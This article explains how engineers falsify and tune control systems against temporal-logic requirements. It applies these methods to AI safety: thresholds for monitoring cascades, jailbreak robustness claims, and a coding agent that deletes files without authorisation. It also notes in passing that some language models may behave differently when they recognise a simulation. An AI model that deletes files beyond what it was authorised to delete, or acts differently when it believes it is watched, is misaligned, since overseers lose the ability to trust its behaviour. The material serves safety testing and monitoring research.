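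Random inputs never broke the first requirement in 15,000 simulations. By the $3/n$ rule for tests with no failures, fewer than about 0.02% of random inputs break it. But GPT-5 broke it with its first suggestion in all ten attempts. The prompts kept the original signal names, so the model could guess that full throttle and no brake would make the car go fast. It may also have seen these public benchmarks in training, and renaming the signals would help separate the two explanations. A system that very rarely fails on random inputs may therefore still be easy to break for someone who understands it.

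GPT-5 had no such advantage on the third requirement, where the car has to gain speed while the engine stays slow. Another system, in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements from the same competition.

The comparison of tools also has an overfitting problem. *2019 ARCH.Category Report Falsification* (2019) shows that both car models were already in use in that year's competition, and Khandait and colleagues note that some tools need tuning for each experiment. One team wrote its search guidance by reverse-engineering the models. The organisers decline to name a winner. The violations are much safer evidence because anyone can replay the input and check the result, as the organisers do for most of the models.

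### Finding the tightest limits a system meets

When an engineer doesn't know what limit to promise, they can leave it blank and use parameter synthesis to find the tightest value that the system meets. Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, applied this to 556 recorded drives through an intersection in Ann Arbor. Human drivers often exceed the posted speed limit by a little, so the team used Breach to find limits that drivers do keep to. For a rule of the form "speed always stays below $v$", the tightest limit is just above the highest speed in the recordings. If the next drive comes from the same source, it has a 1 in 557 chance of being faster than all the recorded drives.

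With a simulator, an engineer can search for runs that break a proposed limit instead of waiting for one. In *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015) asked how long the transmission's engine is sure to stay below 4,500 rpm after the start. A grid of 3,000 simulations suggested about 2.8 seconds. With only 500 simulations, S-TaLiRo found a run in which the engine exceeded the limit within 2.45 seconds, with the throttle almost fully open.

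That one run rules out every promise of 2.45 seconds or longer. It doesn't show that the engine is safe for 2.4 seconds, because another input might cause a violation sooner. For systems like this one, no algorithm can always determine whether a requirement holds, so Hoxha and colleagues guarantee only that the limits they rule out do fail. Similarly, if a developer finds a jailbreak that works within five attempts, a promise that the model withstands ten is false, but a promise that it withstands four may or may not be true.

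### Choosing settings and searching in turn

Counterexample-guided synthesis uses falsification to tune the settings themselves:

1. Choose settings that meet the requirement on every case collected so far.
2. Search for an input that breaks the requirement with those settings.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the cases and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, stop.

Suppose an engine must never exceed 4,750 rpm, and an engineer is choosing the speed at which the controller starts to cut the fuel. A setting of 4,700 passes all the initial cases, but the search then finds a sudden downshift that takes the engine to 4,810. The engineer lowers the setting to 4,620, which handles that case, but the same downshift on a steep descent reaches 4,770. At 4,590, all the collected cases pass and the search finds no more violations.

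The first setting would have passed a fixed test suite that had no downshift. The loop also gives some protection against adaptive overfitting, since a setting that merely fits the old cases still has to pass a new search. But the engineer can't estimate the controller's failure rate in use from the collected cases. The search picked them because earlier settings failed on them, so they aren't a sample of ordinary driving, and the final settings pass all of them by construction. Estimating that rate also requires a random holdout set. Sangfor retrains its guardrail in a similar loop, except that users and attackers do much of the searching.

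The last step establishes more when the search is more thorough. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes a version for writing computer programs in which a logic solver checks all possible inputs, so the loop ends with a proof. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), the loop succeeds if the search finds no counterexample within a fixed number of iterations, which is a much weaker result. The battery-charging version in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) falls in between. It samples the controller's behaviour and stops when the requirement holds with a chosen probability and confidence.

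A failed search is hard to interpret. None of the tools that tried the competition's steam condenser found a violation, which could mean that none exists or that they searched the wrong inputs. A program called Part-X estimates the share of inputs that break a requirement. One transmission requirement is that the car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. For one set of permitted inputs, Part-X's 95% confidence interval for the share of violations was printed as 0 to 0, although Part-X had found a violation in all ten attempts. Random search needed an average of 74 simulations to find one, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs break the requirement. Khandait and colleagues publish Part-X's intervals without analysing them in depth, and at least this one can't be right.

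### A guarantee for every starting condition

An engineer who has equations for the system can replace the search in step 2 with a proof. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. The first stage searches for good settings by running the system from many random starting conditions, adjusting the settings to raise the robustness value, and repeatedly returning to the starting conditions that caused failures. The second stage, reachability analysis, uses the equations to calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach, and checks the requirement on the whole region.

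One example is a quadcopter that must always stay below 1.4 metres, stay above 0.9 metres after the first second, and move up or down at no more than 0.1 metres per second from the third second to the fifth. The method chose six values, including two controller settings and the mass of the body. It then proved that the quadcopter meets the requirement from every starting position and speed in a given range.

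The largest system, a model of a gene network, required choosing 18 values. Only one of the 12 searches succeeded, even with extra training. Picking the best of 12 does no harm here because the proof doesn't use the sampled runs on which the searches were compared. With a test suite alone, the best search might have passed by luck.

The proof still applies only to the equations. If the equations leave out wind, the proof doesn't cover gusts. The method also requires those equations, whereas Breach and S-TaLiRo can work with any simulator that runs.

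### When the requirement is at fault

A controller can satisfy a formula that doesn't express what the engineer meant. Eddeland and colleagues at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology point out that temporal logic is not well established in industry, where engineers from many disciplines have to understand the requirements. Their method lets test engineers draw a requirement as a diagram in Simulink, a program they already use, and translates it into STL. The most direct translation of a ten-second limit on engine speed was more than 31,000 characters long, too long to check by eye, so they use templates to produce shorter formulas.

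One way to check a formula is to generate runs that satisfy it and look at them. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024) discusses a formula for a near collision, in which one car comes within ten metres of the car in front and stays there for at least a second. Early versions produced runs in which one car instantly jumped past the other or drove far above the legal speed limit. The people who wrote the formula had assumed that cars don't do this, and had to add that assumption to the formula. A developer could do the same with a safety requirement for an AI system by writing conversations that technically comply with it and checking whether any are unacceptable.

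A requirement can also be impossible to meet, or "unrealisable". *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two cars approaching a crossing at right angles. Each starts at rest, one metre from the centre. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s². The controller must keep its own car's acceleration between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the two cars must never both be within half a metre of the centre. The argument doesn't depend on the distances being this small.

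After one second, the other car has travelled $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$ metre and is at the centre. Whatever the controller does, the controlled car has travelled between 0.75 and 1.25 metres and is within a quarter of a metre of the centre, so tuning cannot prevent the collision. If the requirement allowed an acceleration of 0.6 m/s², the controlled car would reach the danger zone after 1.29 seconds, just after the other car had left it at 1.22 seconds.

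The method of Ghosh and colleagues finds such conflicts automatically. It turns the requirement and the equations of motion into a set of constraints. When no controller can satisfy them all, an optimisation program isolates a small group of constraints that conflict. The method traces these back to parts of the requirement's formula and suggests changes to the numbers in it. If the changes the engineer has allowed can produce a requirement that a controller can meet, the method always finds one.

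The repair can weaken the system's guarantee or narrow the conditions under which it applies. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, the controlled car must travel at 0.5 m/s or more whenever its rival starts at 0.5 m/s or more. The rival starts at 0.55 m/s and the controlled car starts at rest, so the controlled car breaks the requirement immediately. Applying the rule only to rivals that start above 0.6 m/s would remove the conflict, but only because the rule would no longer cover this race. Ghosh and colleagues restrict the permitted changes to exclude such empty repairs. A developer of a refusal classifier could make the same mistake by excluding the hardest jailbreaks from a requirement until the classifier passed. Whoever is responsible for safety should approve any such change, because it alters the requirement instead of the system.

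### A bound that counts the settings

Engineers who can't prove a requirement for every input can still get a statistical guarantee from random cases, even if they used those cases to choose the settings. In the scenario approach, the engineer draws $N$ cases at random and finds the best settings that meet the requirement on all of them. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) restates a result that follows the work of Calafiore and Campi (2006). With $d$ settings, it is enough to have

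$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted chance that the chosen settings fail on a new random case, and $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the $N$ cases were so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false.

Suppose an engineer tunes four gear-shift speeds and wants a failure rate of at most 1%, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Then

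$$N \ge \frac{2}{0.01}\,(13.8 + 4) \approx 3{,}560.$$

Each further setting adds only 200 cases. The engineer would need about 1,400 cases for the usual 95% confidence, and only about two and a half times as many to cut the chance of being wrong from one in 20 to one in a million. A sharper formula in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) reduces the 3,560 cases to about 2,590.

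The number of settings limits how many cases can influence the result. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020), which tunes a controller this way, explains that with $d$ settings, at most $d$ of the cases determine the best values. The engineer could delete any of the others without changing the result, so they work much like a holdout set.

This holds only if the problem is convex, which requires that, for each case, any blend of two passing settings also passes. Shift speeds could easily violate this. On a certain hill, shifting at 30 or 50 km/h might work well, while shifting at 40 km/h might make the transmission jump back and forth between gears.

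A monitoring cascade with two thresholds raises an alarm on a harmful transcript if the transcript's scores pass both. A transcript that raises an alarm at two pairs of thresholds also raises one at any pair in between, so choosing the thresholds is a convex problem. With two thresholds to set ($d = 2$), about 1,000 random harmful transcripts can support a 1% limit on misses at 95% confidence. The developer sets each threshold at the lowest score that any of these transcripts receives at that stage.

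False alarms are not convex in the two thresholds. A harmless conversation that scores 0.5 at both stages gets through with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.2 and 0.6, but raises an alarm at the midpoint, 0.4 and 0.4. So the developer would have to check the false alarm rate on separate data.

The scenario approach requires the settings to pass every case, which is a practical disadvantage here. One mislabelled transcript with a score near zero would force a threshold down until the monitor flagged almost everything. Learn then Test can tolerate some misses, but it needs a list of candidate settings fixed in advance, while the scenario approach covers every possible threshold value.

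Campi and colleagues later extended the theory to non-convex problems. The engineer first tunes the settings, and then finds a small group of $k$ cases that would have led the same procedure to the same settings on their own. With confidence $1 - \beta$, the chance of failure on a new case is at most

$$\varepsilon(k) = 1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{1/(N-k)}.$$

With 3,560 cases and the same one-in-a-million chance of error, the limit is about 1.4% if four cases determined the settings, and 4% if twenty did. In principle, the limit could also apply to an automated procedure that rewrites a monitor's instructions, even though instructions have no fixed number of settings. The final wording would have to pass all $N$ cases, and rerunning the procedure on only the $k$ cases that determined it would have to produce exactly the same wording.

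All these bounds require cases drawn at random from the conditions of use. Cases that a falsification tool finds don't count towards $N$, so an engineer who uses both methods should keep the two sets of cases separate.

### A requirement for a language-model agent

A coding agent's requirement might be that it never deletes more than ten files without the user's authorisation in a session of 200 actions, and that it pauses within three actions of every unauthorised deletion. Let $n$ be the number of files it has deleted without authorisation so far, and let "deleted" be true only at an action that makes such a deletion. If the formula counts time in actions, the requirement becomes

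$$\Box_{[0,200]}(n \le 10) \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,200]}\big(\text{deleted} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\,\text{paused}\big).$$

The arrow means "if … then". The settings to tune could be the monitor's alarm threshold and the number of actions the agent may take between approvals. In a session where the agent deletes seven files without authorisation, the robustness value of the first half is $10 - 7 = 3$, so a search program could look for prompts that bring it down to 2 and then 1. The second half is harder to search because "deleted" and "paused" are either true or false, so they don't measure how close the agent came to a violation.

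Researchers have started to apply temporal logic to agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the dominant language for specifying what such agents must do. But the survey also notes that classical versions assume a system either has a property or lacks it, while an agent may respond to the same prompt differently each time. Hoxha and colleagues similarly assume that their simulators always produce the same run from the same input. For agents, the requirement has to include a probability, such as "at least 99.9% of sessions satisfy this formula", and testers need to run each input several times.

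*ProbGuard* (2025) calculates such probabilities while an agent is working. It observes the agent's behaviour and builds a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. From this it estimates how likely the agent is to meet the requirement from its current state. The tests cover self-driving cars and simulated household robots. The estimate depends on the observed behaviour, so it may be wrong when the agent encounters something new.

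Other work enforces the rules directly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% compliance and no harm on its benchmarks for Agent-C, a system that checks rules about the order of actions as the agent generates them. The design should nearly guarantee full compliance, since the system blocks any action that breaks a rule. The harm result depends on whether the written rules covered every harm in those benchmarks. *Confidence over Time* (2026) is closer to parameter synthesis because it uses STL formulas with adjustable thresholds and time limits. It applies them to a model's confidence at each step of its reasoning, which indicates whether an answer is likely to be right but not whether it is harmful.

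None of this tunes an agent's deployment settings the way engineers tune a transmission, and three things those engineers rely on are largely missing for agents. One is a model of the environment. A car simulator has to model the physics of an engine and a road, but a simulator for an agent would have to model websites, other people's code and users who change their minds. Some language models can also recognise that they are in a simulation and may then behave differently, which a transmission can't do.

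Vehicle engineers can also measure how close a controller is to failing. A comparable measure is harder to find for an AI system. Counting deleted files, for example, treats ten temporary files as worse than one customer database. A harm classifier's score could be used instead, but it measures how suspicious a conversation looks, so a search for high scores would mostly find attacks that the classifier already catches. To find the ones it misses, the search needs another way to tell that a low-scoring conversation is harmful.

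The third difficulty is that prompts can vary far more than the transmission's inputs. The transmission's throttle runs from 0 to 100 and its brake from 0 to 325, and in one version of the competition each can jump only once every five seconds. A prompt can be any text up to a million tokens long, and human red-teamers have to use their judgement to choose which ones to try.

A developer can get much closer to the engineers' position by working on one narrow task at a time. AmPermBench's prompts for cancelling computing jobs already vary in a few controlled ways, such as how explicit the request is. The jobs exist only in a test environment, and the number of wrongly cancelled jobs is a reasonable measure of harm. A falsification tool could search the prompt variations for the requests that cause the most wrong cancellations. The developer could then adjust the agent's autonomy limits and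 search again.
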